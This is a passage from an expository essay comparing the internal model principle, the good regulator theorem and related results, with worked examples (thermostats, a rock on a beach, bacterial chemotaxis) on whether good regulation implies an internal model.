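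Assumption 4 can also fail harmlessly. For example, the original pursuer could have a switch that stays on or off forever, depending on how it started. The target's position doesn't determine whether the switch is on, so the assumption is false, but anyone who sees the pursuer on square 2 still knows that the target is there too. By the definition above, the target would now be a model of the pursuer, since its four states simplify the pursuer's eight. Detectability across the whole attracting system is enough to read the environment's state from the controller, even without Assumption 4, because each controller state then belongs to a single joint state, which includes the environment's state.

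The assumption is easier to defend for linear systems, because the linear theorem's stability condition makes the effects of the plant's and controller's starting states die out. A nonlinear system can be well regulated and still keep a permanent memory of its past, as the pursuer with the switch does.

### Small errors, noise and chance

Assumption 3 also causes difficulties. As Harwood understands it, the error in many real control systems becomes small but never reaches zero, so the controller never stops receiving input. One remedy would be to count small errors as zero. He doubts that this works for every system, because the neglected errors might grow in a chaotic one.

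In the sunny room, widening the good set excludes the controller with the useful model and admits one without it. Suppose the set includes every temperature within a tenth of a degree of the target. The integral controller keeps adding up errors inside this band, so its next state depends on the room as well as on its own present state, and it does not satisfy the error feedback condition. A proportional controller with a gain of 99 also keeps the room inside the band, at an error of 0.01. It satisfies the condition, but only because it has no memory, and the theorem then yields a model with one state.

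Noise makes the autonomy assumption harder to meet. Baltieri and colleagues describe an error feedback controller with a margin around its target. The controller must react to noise to keep the system inside the margin, so it isn't autonomous there. They add that many other control strategies also violate the assumption.

The theorem covers only deterministic systems. If the target on the ring tossed a coin each turn to decide whether to go left or right, a pursuer would have to watch it to keep up, so no autonomous pursuer could succeed, however elaborate its internal states. Wonham writes that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence" and lists adaptation and learning among the questions it leaves open.

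### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

A proof this short raises the suspicion that the theorem assumes its conclusion. The premises are that the controller follows its own rule and that its states distinguish between different exosystem states. The conclusion is that the controller keeps track of the exosystem by following that rule.

The suspicion is right if error feedback applies only to A and not to the rest of K. In that case, error feedback and detectability both hold if and only if γ is one-to-one on A. The proof above gives one direction. The other holds because neither condition can fail when no two settled states share a controller state. The rule α_C then always exists, because when every state of a system has its own label, one can copy the system's dynamics onto the labels. The same argument works for any set of states that the system never leaves, whether those states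 are good or disastrous.

Defenders of the theorem can reply that its conditions describe how real error-driven controllers work. An engineer can often check the error feedback condition from a wiring diagram, without knowing anything about the controller's states. The condition holds if the error is the only signal that enters the controller. The theorem then supplies information that the engineer did not put in. Harwood, despite his criticisms, accepts that the proof is correct and that the linear version describes useful regulators. Wonham's second assertion also partly answers the objection, because it derives the controller's autonomy from robustness instead of assuming it.

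The reply depends on applying error feedback to the whole of K. Consider a controller that stores the latest reading from a sunlight sensor and sends the opposite command. In the settled system, its stored value is constant and equals d, just like the integrator's. But when the room happens to be at the right temperature, the integrator keeps its value for the next step, while the sensor-reading controller replaces its value with the new sensor reading. Therefore, only the integrator satisfies error feedback.

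Yet both controllers end up with states that correspond one-to-one to the sunshine, so finding such a correspondence does not show that a system works by error feedback. Where there is no wiring diagram, as in a trained network, testing for error feedback means recording the controller's states and checking whether they follow a rule of their own. If they do, that already establishes most of what the theorem would have proved.

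## Must every good regulator contain a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) made a bolder claim six years before Wonham published the general theorem. Its theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and requires neither error feedback nor detectability. Conant and Ashby thought it proved that the brain must model its environment, because the brain regulates its owner's survival.

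Their result is now known as the good regulator theorem. It has more than 1,700 citations, according to the online post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024). The proof is correct, or nearly so, but its conclusion is much weaker than the paper's title.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their set-up, a system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an action, which together with the state determines an outcome. A regulator is simply a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state.

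Conant and Ashby first define good regulation as keeping the outcome inside a good set. They then switch to a different measure, the *entropy* of the outcome:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero if one outcome is certain. They chose it because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's catch. An optimal regulator is one that makes H as small as possible.

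Suppose the weather outside a room is cold, mild or hot, with equal probability, and a device can heat, cool or do nothing. If it heats in cold weather, cools in hot weather and otherwise does nothing, the room is always comfortable and H = 0. Now suppose that in cold weather the device tosses a coin to decide between heating and doing nothing. The room is comfortable with probability 5/6 and cold with probability 1/6, so H is about 0.65. (The numbers come from an example in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*.)

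The coin toss can't be optimal. Whenever a regulator's random choice in some state can lead to two different outcomes, one of them is at least as likely overall as the other. Shifting probability towards that outcome makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state.

An optimal regulator can still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome. For example, a device with two identical heaters could pick at random which one to switch on. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Without the unnecessary randomness, a regulator takes exactly one action for each state of the system. The whole theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators choose their action as a function of the system's state.

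### Why this is less than the title claims

Conant and Ashby concede in their comments on the proof that the word "every" is wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to the device with two heaters, which regulates as well as any other.

A bigger problem is that Conant and Ashby's definition of "model" allows a function that gives the same action in every state. The box in the insulated room, for example, stays off in any weather. It is a simplest optimal regulator, so by their definition it is a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

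In the proof, the regulator also has full access to the system's state when it selects an action. It therefore never has to reconstruct the state from incomplete measurements, which is what people usually want a model for.

Low entropy also doesn't mean that the outcome is good. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, in which a thermostat achieves very low entropy by reliably heating a room to 350°F.

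In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a model is a static mapping from states to actions, whereas in the internal model principle it is something that reproduces how the disturbance changes over time. The feedforward controller in the sunny room has no internal model, but it would count as a model under the theorem because its command is a function of the sunshine. The integral controller has an internal model, but it would not count as a model under the theorem until it has settled, because until then its command also depends on past errors.

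Conant and Ashby preferred feedforward to error-controlled regulation, which they called "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. In their example, a cow in a stream of icy air senses the cold through its skin and produces more heat before its blood has cooled at all. The brain centre that responds to a fall in blood temperature acts only as a reserve. But this argument assumes that the animal responds correctly to the cold, and Conant and Ashby's theorem has no robustness condition. The feedforward controller in the sunny room failed as soon as its actuator weakened.

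Readers of the 2024 post disagreed about whether the theorem covers feedback. The post's main example was a thermostat that measures the weather, and one commenter objected that a real thermostat measures the room. The post's author suggested splitting the feedback loop into time steps and applying the diagram to each. The commenter replied that the regulator would still be responding to the previous outcome, with no direct link from the weather.

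### Wentworth's repair

In 2021 Wentworth proposed a version in which the regulator must store some information from an observation before learning which task it faces.

Suppose a heating controller reads its outdoor sensors in the evening and calculates the probability p of frost. The next day it must choose whether to protect the pipes. Protection costs c, and frost costs 1 if the pipes are unprotected, so the controller should protect them whenever p is greater than c. If c is always 0.5, the controller only needs to store whether p was above 0.5, which takes one bit.

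But if c can be any number between 0 and 1, and the controller learns it only the next day, one bit is no longer enough. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 require different decisions when c is 0.25. Any other two probabilities also have some value of c between them, so the controller must remember p itself.

Wentworth's theorem generalises this. It has four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
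2. Its information arrives in two rounds, and it has to carry the first round forward in memory.
3. It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The tasks are varied enough that, for any two different probability distributions over the system's states, at least one task has a different best decision.

The memory must then correspond one-to-one to the *posterior*, the probability distribution over the system's states given the first observation. Observations that lead to the same posterior call for the same decisions, so a regulator that stores as little as possible won't distinguish between them. If two observations lead to different posteriors, some task requires different decisions, so the memory must differ too.

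This is a much better notion of a model, but it depends on the third condition. A controller with memory to spare could store the raw sensor readings and work out the probability of frost the next day. It also depends on the range of tasks. If every task concerns frost, the controller can forget everything it learned about the wind. The posterior also describes only a single moment. Wentworth's theorem doesn't establish whether the memory changes as the weather does, which is central to the internal model principle.

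### Agents that can't see everything

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, have many examples of agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers these agents too. It requires neither optimality nor full knowledge of the system. To get this generality, they give up the idea that a model is a property of the system alone.

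They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The environment here includes both the plant and the exosystem. In each time step:

1. The agent, in state x, takes the action r(x).
2. The environment, in state y, moves to a new state y′ and sends the agent a sensor reading o.
3. The agent moves to a new state x′ = u(x, o), which depends on its old state and the reading.

The good set K is a set of pairs (x, y), so it can put conditions on the environment, the agent or both. For example, it could require the temperature of a room, or of an animal's own body, to be within a certain range. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty subset of K that the system never leaves once inside. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. This doesn't require the system to reach R from states outside it, unlike the internal stability condition in Wonham's theorem.

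A simple thermostat shows how this works. Its state is "on" or "off", and the room gets one degree warmer per step when it is on and one degree cooler when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "fine" at 20 and "warm" at 21 or above. The thermostat stays on until it reads "warm" and then stays off until it reads "cold". The target is 19 to 21 degrees, so K contains six pairs. Four of them form a cycle:

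(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19).

These four pairs are the regulating set. The other two, (on, 21) and (off, 19), lead straight out of K, to 22 and 18 degrees.

### Beliefs and norms

Virgo and colleagues define two maps from the agent's states to sets of environment states. The *belief map* is

ψ(x) = all y for which (x, y) is in R.

It gives the states that the environment might be in, according to an agent in state x. For the thermostat, ψ(on) is 19 or 20 degrees and ψ(off) is 20 or 21. The *normative map* is

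φ(x) = all y for which (x, y) is in K.

It gives the environment states that meet the agent's goal. For the thermostat, these are 19, 20 and 21 degrees, whether the thermostat is on or off.

The word "belief" is justified only if the beliefs change in a sensible way. Suppose we know only that the environment's state is in the set ψ(x). From the agent's action and how the environment works, we can work out every possible next state, then discard those that don't fit the next sensor reading. The belief map is *consistent* if all the remaining states are in ψ(x′), the belief that goes with the agent's new state. The new belief may include extra states, since the agent is allowed to forget.

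| Thermostat | Belief | Reading | Temperatures that fit | New state | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | Fine | 20 | On | 19 or 20 |
| On | 19 or 20 | Warm | 21 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | Fine | 20 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | Cold | 19 | On | 19 or 20 |

In every row, the temperature that fits is among those in the new belief, so the map is consistent. The thermostat also forgets something in every row, because only one temperature fits but the new belief contains two. The reading "fine", for example, narrows the temperature to 20, but a thermostat with only two states can't retain that. "Cold" never occurs while the thermostat is on and its beliefs are true, so the definition requires nothing in that case.

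The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with good set K and regulating set R, if and only if ψ is consistent, at least one of the agent's states has a non-empty belief, and ψ(x) is contained in φ(x) for every x. The last condition means that the agent's goal is met in every situation it believes possible.

The proof matches these conditions one by one to the definition of a regulating set:

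- The system never leaves R if, whenever y is in ψ(x), the next environment state y′ is in ψ(x′). Sorting the possible next states by the sensor reading that comes with them turns this into the definition of consistency.
- R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty.
- R lies inside K exactly when every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x).

Every step works in both directions. As Virgo and colleagues write, the two maps are the regulating set and the good set "in disguise".

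The thermostat fails the error feedback condition of Wonham's theorem, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Within the good set, "on" is followed by "on" at 19 degrees and by "off" at 20, so the thermostat's current state alone doesn't determine its next state. The embodied-agent theorem does apply, and under it the thermostat has beliefs that depend on what it senses.

### The doorstop

The theorem applies to every good regulator, including trivial ones. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open. It has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading. If it holds the door open, a regulating set R exists, so the theorem assigns the doorstop a model of its environment, which may be very complicated, and a belief that the state is somewhere in R. This belief can never change because the doorstop has only one state, and it remains true because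 the system never leaves R.

Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one is left. The beliefs the theorem assigns to the detective would change with each clue and reflect what the detective actually knows. Most regulators fall somewhere in between. They suggest that what matters is how closely an agent's state is "intertwined" with its environment, but don't offer a way to measure this.

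Without such a measure, the theorem can't distinguish agents that have a real model from those that don't, so any network that regulates something will test positive. The informative part is how many different beliefs the belief map contains (two for the thermostat, one for the doorstop) and how those beliefs respond to what the network senses.

### Who decides what counts as good?

Virgo and colleagues state explicitly that the observer supplies the good set, K, which the definition leaves open. A robot's designer might take K from the specification, while a biologist studying an animal might choose K to represent a hypothesis about how it evolved. The observer also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, and picks one regulating set if there are several. Two observers who choose differently may attribute different beliefs and goals to the same system.

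This freedom is large enough that any agent can count as a good regulator. If K contains every possible pair of states, the system can never leave it. Even a broken thermostat that is always off counts as a good regulator of a cold room. The definition is also nearly symmetrical, so an observer could treat the room as the agent and say that it regulates the thermostat.

Virgo and colleagues don't think this makes the choice arbitrary. The system's dynamics are a physical fact and determine which beliefs are consistent. No observer can treat the working thermostat as a good regulator for keeping the room at exactly 20 degrees, because no regulating set fits that goal. They suggest that researchers could reduce the observer's role by comparing all possible goals, scoring each interpretation, or prioritizing an organism's survival. For now, the theorem takes the goal as an input, so it can't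 be evidence that the system has that goal.

### An internal model as a filter that ignores its observations

*Bayesian filtering* is a standard way to track a hidden state that changes over time. A filter starts with a probability for each possible state, predicts how the state will change, and revises the probabilities when an observation arrives. The *possibilistic* version keeps only a list of the possible states, as the thermostat's belief map does.

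*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* shows that an internal model in the control-theory sense is a special case of this kind of filter. A map takes system states to controller states, so each controller state corresponds to the set of system states that map to it. That set can serve as the controller's belief, and the paper proves that these beliefs change consistently.

For example, when the pursuer on the ring has caught the target on square 2, its belief is that the target is on square 2. One turn later both are on square 3. If the target carries a lamp that the pursuer ignores, the belief at square 2 contains two possibilities, "square 2, lamp on" and "square 2, lamp off".

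Filters that come from internal models are unusual in two ways. First, they don't use observations. The controller is autonomous once the system has settled, so its next belief depends only on its present one. For this to be consistent, the filter must use a blurred version of the real dynamics. The real lamp alternates between on and off, so seeing it lit would reveal that it will be off next turn. In the blurred version, it may be on or off next turn whatever its present state, so seeing it doesn't help predict its next state. Second, the beliefs never overlap, because each system state corresponds to a single controller state. The thermostat's beliefs do overlap, because 20 degrees is possible whether the thermostat is on or off.

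The internal model principle therefore describes a narrow class of models. A researcher who looks only for a part of the network that runs on its own, in step with the disturbance, would miss any part that tracks it by updating on new inputs.

### A model of what?

Even a model that does use its observations may cover less of the environment than it seems to. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations from actions, for any sequence of actions. An agent model predicts actions from observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment. They define each model's states by grouping together all histories that lead to the same predictions. Unlike the embodied-agent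 theorem, their framework includes probabilities.

They illustrate the difference with a hidden bit, 0 or 1. One action resets the bit to a random value, the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading of it. An agent that kept leaving the bit alone could collect more and more evidence about its value, and a full environment model needs infinitely many states to allow for this. But if the agent is a simple controller that never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, the joint model has only five states.

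Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to the actions the agent might take. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. In the example, the restricted model has five ordinary states and a sixth for actions the agent would never take. A researcher who found the five ordinary states inside the controller could use them to predict its next reading, but not what would happen if the controller left the bit alone a third time.

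## Can a system with no real model satisfy the criteria?

Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists sometimes cite the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle as proof that an intelligent agent needs a model of the world. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), argues that neither result supports this, because both define "model" so loosely that systems with no real model qualify. One of his examples is a 2013 article that cites the good regulator theorem to show that the brain must build and use a model. The article uses "model" to mean something that can simulate possible futures, which is much more than the theorem's definition requires.

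A triviality argument attacks a definition by showing that it includes things that plainly don't belong. Anyone who accepts the argument can replace the definition, give up the concept, or accept that the concept covers far more than people thought. Thobani would rather replace the definition, while Virgo and colleagues in effect accepted the broader concept when they allowed a doorstop to have beliefs under their theorem.

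He concentrates on Wonham's 2018 version of the principle because it is the most general, and takes two criteria for an internal model from its conclusions:

1. The controller's states follow an update rule of their own.
2. Each exosystem state corresponds to one controller state, and different exosystem states correspond to different controller states.

### A bicycle on bumpy ground

Thobani's first example is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, the plant is the frame and the controller is the spring. The ground's state is its height, H, and the change in height before the next time step, ΔH. The spring's state is its length and the change in that length. The bicycle is on target when the frame is not moving up or down, which happens exactly when ΔH = 0.

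The bumps gradually die out. At every step the ground rises by ΔH, which then halves, or drops to zero if it was already below 0.1. If the height H starts at 0 and ΔH at 0.8, H goes through 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, then stays at 1.55.

The height of the ground determines the length of the spring, and different heights give different lengths, so the spring meets the second criterion. It also meets the first, because the ground follows a rule and the spring's length therefore follows a corresponding one. But the spring doesn't use this correspondence to predict anything. The correspondence exists only because the ground pushes on the spring, and it disappears if someone lifts the bicycle.

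The bicycle fits these criteria better than it fits the theorem's conditions. Wonham requires a settled, on-target joint state for every exosystem state, and sloping ground has no such state because the frame is moving. The theorem applies if the ground is always level, at whatever height, and the spring's length always matches that height. The internal model is then just the rule "stay the same", which the integrator in the sunny room also follows once the error is zero.

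Without its integrator, the sunny room settles one degree too warm. The bicycle frame doesn't need its spring in the same way, because with a rigid rod instead, it still stops moving up and down wherever the ground is level.

An obvious repair is to tighten Wonham's error feedback condition by requiring that the exosystem not affect the controller at all while regulation is perfect. This excludes the spring but still allows the integrator, which would hold its command if someone unplugged its thermometer once the error was zero. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle would then have to check whether their own cases meet the stricter condition, and he also gives an example that meets it.

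### A rock on a beach

The example borrows from an older debate about computation. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) examines Hilary Putnam's claim that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam assumed that a physical system never repeats its exact total state, because radiation from natural clocks always reaches it. If the system is in a different state at every moment, someone can pair those states with the steps of any such machine.

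Thobani's controller has two parts. One is a clock that is in a different state at every time step. The other is a trace, such as a scratch on a rock, which depends on the exosystem's starting state and never changes afterwards. The clock gives the time t and the trace gives the starting state. Applying the exosystem's rule t times to that starting state gives its present state, so the controller's state determines the exosystem's state.

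The reverse is not yet true, because the same exosystem state can occur at many different times. Thobani solves this by *coarse-graining*, which here means treating as one group all the controller states that ever occur alongside the same exosystem state. Each exosystem state then has one group, and the groups follow the exosystem's rule. This meets both criteria, even though nothing outside affects the controller after the start.

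In the example, high and low waves alternate on a beach. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock up the beach, beyond the reach of later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where it stays. The rock's location is the trace, and its radioactivity is the clock. Harwood simplifies the example by having one wave arrive every hour and recording only whether the number of hours is even or odd.

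| Hour | Wave, if the first is high | Rock | Wave, if the first is low | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | Even, beach | Low | Even, seabed |
| 1 | Low | Odd, beach | High | Odd, seabed |
| 2 | High | Even, beach | Low | Even, seabed |
| 3 | Low | Odd, beach | High | Odd, seabed |

The rock's states fall into two groups: "even, beach" and "odd, seabed" occur with high waves, while "odd, beach" and "even, seabed" occur with low waves. The rock switches groups every hour, just as the waves alternate. By Thobani's two criteria, the rock contains a model of the waves, although it has no effect on them and does nothing with the information.

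The rock also satisfies Wonham's conditions only if we exclude some starting states. Suppose the clock reads "odd" when the first wave arrives. A high wave then puts the rock in the state "odd, beach", which belongs with low waves, and the rock stays permanently out of step with the waves. Wonham requires the system to settle from every starting state, so the rock fails if such starts are possible. If someone rules them out, the match between rock and waves depends on whoever set the clock.

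### Two clocks in different towns

Harwood gives a simpler example of two clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. As long as both tell the right time, their states correspond one to one, so each is a model of the other by the theorem's standard. But if someone breaks the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running as before.

The clocks satisfy the 1976 conditions, as Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* explains them, because those conditions start from a set of good states that the system never leaves. They fail the 2018 conditions because clocks set to different hours always stay the same number of hours apart. If each clock shows only the hour, the clocks agree in 12 of their 144 joint states, and none of the other 132 ever leads to agreement.

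*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* calls a model trivial if the modelled system splits into the model and a remainder, with no influence between them. The clocks meet this definition when all 144 joint states are considered, because the time shown in Aberystwyth then gives no information about the time shown in Brighton. The Aberystwyth clock is informative about the Brighton clock only because somebody set both correctly.

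Harwood lists other shortcomings besides the missing causal link. The abstract theorem applies even to controllers that never act, and it doesn't cover anything outside the good set. Harwood points out that a detailed model of utopia would help someone who already lived there, but anyone trying to create one would also need to know what the world is like now.

The good set also has no degrees, so a state just outside it counts the same as one far outside it. Finally, the theorem doesn't allow for randomness. If the waves broke their pattern even once, the rock would be out of step from then on, because it can't detect the change. Harwood concludes that the theorem's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour. He suggests trying to combine the theorem with the good regulator theorem and its relatives, which allow for random environments.

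### What would a real model need?

Cutting the controller off from the exosystem while it is on target excludes the spring, but not the rock or the clocks. A stronger requirement, which cognitive scientists call *decouplability*, is that a model can run offline, without any outside influence, as when someone imagines a route before walking it. Full decouplability gives the wrong results because the rock and the clocks can run offline indefinitely, while the integrator needs an error signal whenever the room is off target. Thobani also thinks full decoupling is too strong and suspects that a weaker degree would be enough.

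Another possible requirement is that an observer be able to identify the model's states without looking at the environment. Thobani defines the rock's coarse-grained states by the waves that accompany them. To tell which coarse-grained state the rock is in, an observer would have to look at the waves or consult a list of clock states, which would be infinitely long because the clock never repeats. The requirement therefore excludes Thobani's rock, but not Harwood's simplified one, which has only four states. A surfer who knew which of those states go with high waves could use the simplified rock to forecast the next high wave.

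*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) gives a condition of this kind, called sufficiency, that can be checked using only information available inside the robot. The paper proves that if the condition holds, the robot's internal structure mirrors that of its environment.

Unrestricted mappings cause the same trouble in research on neural networks. In *causal abstraction*, researchers treat a network as implementing an algorithm if some mapping makes changes to the network's activity match changes to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping can be as complex as necessary. They also perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

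Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, see a resemblance between a permissive definition of implementation and internal model principles, neither of which restricts the mapping. They are willing to accept such a definition, but they deny that every mapping it allows is a good explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the system will do in new situations. By that standard, Harwood's even-odd rule is better than a list of the rock's states during the first hundred hours, which doesn't help predict what the rock will do when the next wave comes.

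Thobani proposes that a model must make predictions about its target that an agent can use to succeed at a task. Geiger and colleagues describe three similar criteria for when part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong.

One way to check whether a system uses its supposed model is to force the model into a wrong state. If someone holds the integrator's stored value at 0.5 instead of 1, the sunny room settles half a degree too warm. Resetting the rock's clock affects only the clock. Clamping the bicycle's spring at the wrong length makes no difference either, since the frame still stops moving up and down on level ground.

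The definition of "use" matters. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires that a network's output depend on its input only through the world model. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose movements depend only on its position in a simplified floor plan. A spring might pass this part of the definition, because the force it exerts depends on its length. The paper adds checks that the model is not a trivial consequence of the network's data or task. The spring would presumably fail these checks, because its input is the height of the ground.

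Thobani also allows the user to be a person. Someone in Aberystwyth who checks the local clock to see whether a shop in Brighton has opened is using it as a model of the Brighton clock. So the clock can be a model for one person and not for another, although its mechanism is the same.

| Example | Cut off while on target? | Runs fully offline? | States identifiable without the environment? | Guides success? |
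|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle spring | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rock, endless clock | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rock, even-odd clock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone relies on it |
| Aberystwyth clock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone relies on it |
| Integrator | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Guiding success is therefore the most useful of the four requirements, but it is unclear whether the integrator meets Thobani's version of it. The integrator's stored value keeps the room on target and amounts to a forecast that the sunshine will continue. But the integrator can't compare possible futures, which is what many people want a model for.

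### Does robustness protect the linear theorem?

Thobani's examples target the abstract criteria. The linear theorem is harder to satisfy because regulation must be robust even to changes in how the disturbance enters the plant. This excludes systems that are on target by luck. The perfectly insulated room, for example, stays at the right temperature with its controller switched off. But if a crack lets in 1% of the sunshine, the room settles 0.01 degrees too warm and the controller does not correct the error.

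The same is true of any controller whose commands have no effect. With a constant disturbance w, the plant settles where Ax + Pw = 0, so the final error is

e = (Q − CA⁻¹P)w.

Even if the bracket is zero, a small change in Q makes it non-zero. Robust regulation in the linear sense therefore requires a controller that acts on the plant, and neither the rock nor the Aberystwyth clock does. The two clocks also fail because the linear theorem requires the error to vanish from every starting state.

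Whether the bicycle satisfies the theorem's premises depends on which changes to the system count. In a simple linear model, the height of the frame, x, follows the height of the ground, w, according to dx/dt = w − x. The error is the frame's vertical speed, e = w − x, so Q, the coefficient of w in the error, is 1. On level ground the error goes to zero however stiff the spring is. Changing Q to 1.01 leaves an error of 0.01w, so the bicycle doesn't satisfy the premises if that change counts. But no change to a real bicycle could have this effect, because a frame at rest always has zero speed. If only physically possible changes count, the bicycle regulates robustly, but the theorem no longer guarantees an internal model.

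Checking the linear theorem's premises therefore guards against false positives better than checking its conclusion. Anything constant, including the rock's location, obeys dz/dt = 0 and so matches the model of a constant disturbance. Any free-running oscillator with the right period reproduces a daily cycle. A researcher who found such a component in a network could not infer from that alone that it regulated anything.

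However, the theorem places the model inside the feedback loop. The integrator receives the error and its output changes the room, while the rock has no such connections. This answers Harwood's complaint about actions, and the stability condition ensures that the system reaches its target. But the model still represents only the disturbance, not the bad states the system passes through on the way to its target. Persistent random disturbances also remain a problem because they keep the error from settling at zero.

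## Has the principle revealed hidden controllers in living things?

Living cells are the closest precedent for a trained network, because nobody designed them and nothing marks off one part of a cell as its controller. The best-studied case is *chemotaxis*, the way the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food.

### How a bacterium adapts

*E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by short tumbles that turn it in a random direction. The textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that the cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it compares them over time. The cell tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising, so it drifts towards the source. If the concentration then stays constant, the tumbling frequency returns to its earlier value within minutes. This keeps the cell sensitive to small changes across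 five orders of magnitude of background concentration.

Biologists call this *perfect adaptation*, or *robust perfect adaptation* if it persists when the cell's own parameters change. In control theory terms, the attractant is a constant disturbance and the tumbling frequency is the regulated variable.

The tumbling frequency depends on the activity of receptors on the cell's surface. Attractant makes a receptor less likely to be active, while small chemical tags called methyl groups make it more likely. An enzyme called CheR adds the tags and another, CheB, removes them. Earlier models explained adaptation by assuming that the rates of these reactions were finely tuned. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no tuning. CheR works at a constant rate, and CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In the simplest version,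 the number of tagged receptors, m, and the total activity, A, obey

dm/dt = R − B·A/(K + A),

where R and B are the top speeds of the two enzymes and K is a constant. The tagging stops changing only when A = KR/(B − R). The attractant doesn't appear in this formula, so the activity settles at the same value whatever the concentration.

Suppose R = 1, B = 3 and K = 1, so the activity settles at 0.5. If half of the tagged receptors are active, m must be 1. An attractant that halves that fraction cuts the activity to 0.25. CheB then removes fewer tags than CheR adds, so m rises to 2, which returns the activity to 0.5. The tagging works like the integrator in the sunny room. Its level changes only while the activity differs from 0.5, and its final level depends on the amount of attractant.

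Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller model by changing its reaction rates and protein concentrations at random, which gave 6,157 altered systems. When they changed every parameter by a factor of two, over 80% of the systems still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time, about 10 minutes in the original model, varied widely.

### Changing the proteins in real cells

Alon, Surette and colleagues tried this in living bacteria in 1999. They engineered cells so that an added chemical controlled the amount of CheR, gave the cells a saturating dose of attractant and recorded their tumbling under a microscope. The values below are readings from their graphs in *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*. A precision of 1 means perfect adaptation.

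| CheR, relative to normal | Precision | Adaptation time (minutes) | Tumbles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.13 | 22.0 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 13.0 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.83 | 4.9 | 0.50 |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| 5.7 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The adaptation time changed by a factor of 22 and the steady tumbling frequency more than tripled, but the precision stayed within 20% of perfect. The model predicts this pattern. In the formula above, raising R from 1 to 1.5 moves the settled activity from 0.5 to 1, but the settled activity still doesn't depend on the concentration of attractant. The cell therefore has no fixed target, and a researcher who looked for one tumbling frequency that every cell maintains would have missed the regulation.

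*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) then connected the result to control theory by showing that integral control is built into the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model. It also argued that any robust implementation of perfect adaptation needs integral control in some form. *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks* (Xiao and Doyle) describes it as well known that robust perfect adaptation and integral control occur together in a large class of nonlinear systems.

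The principle didn't lead anyone to the controller in this case. Biochemists already knew that changes in tagging compensate for the attractant, and Barkai and Leibler had published their model three years earlier. Yi and colleagues added a reason to think that any replacement for the model would also have to contain an integrator.

Real cells also don't adapt perfectly. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that adaptation in *E. coli* becomes less precise as attractant concentration rises. Even the simple model has to fail at some point, because a cell has a limited number of receptors to tag. More generally, *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* treats many models of adaptation as limiting cases, which arise when certain reaction rates or concentrations tend to zero or infinity. An exact theorem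 can still be a useful guide here, but only because the cell nearly meets its conditions.

### Sontag's theorem

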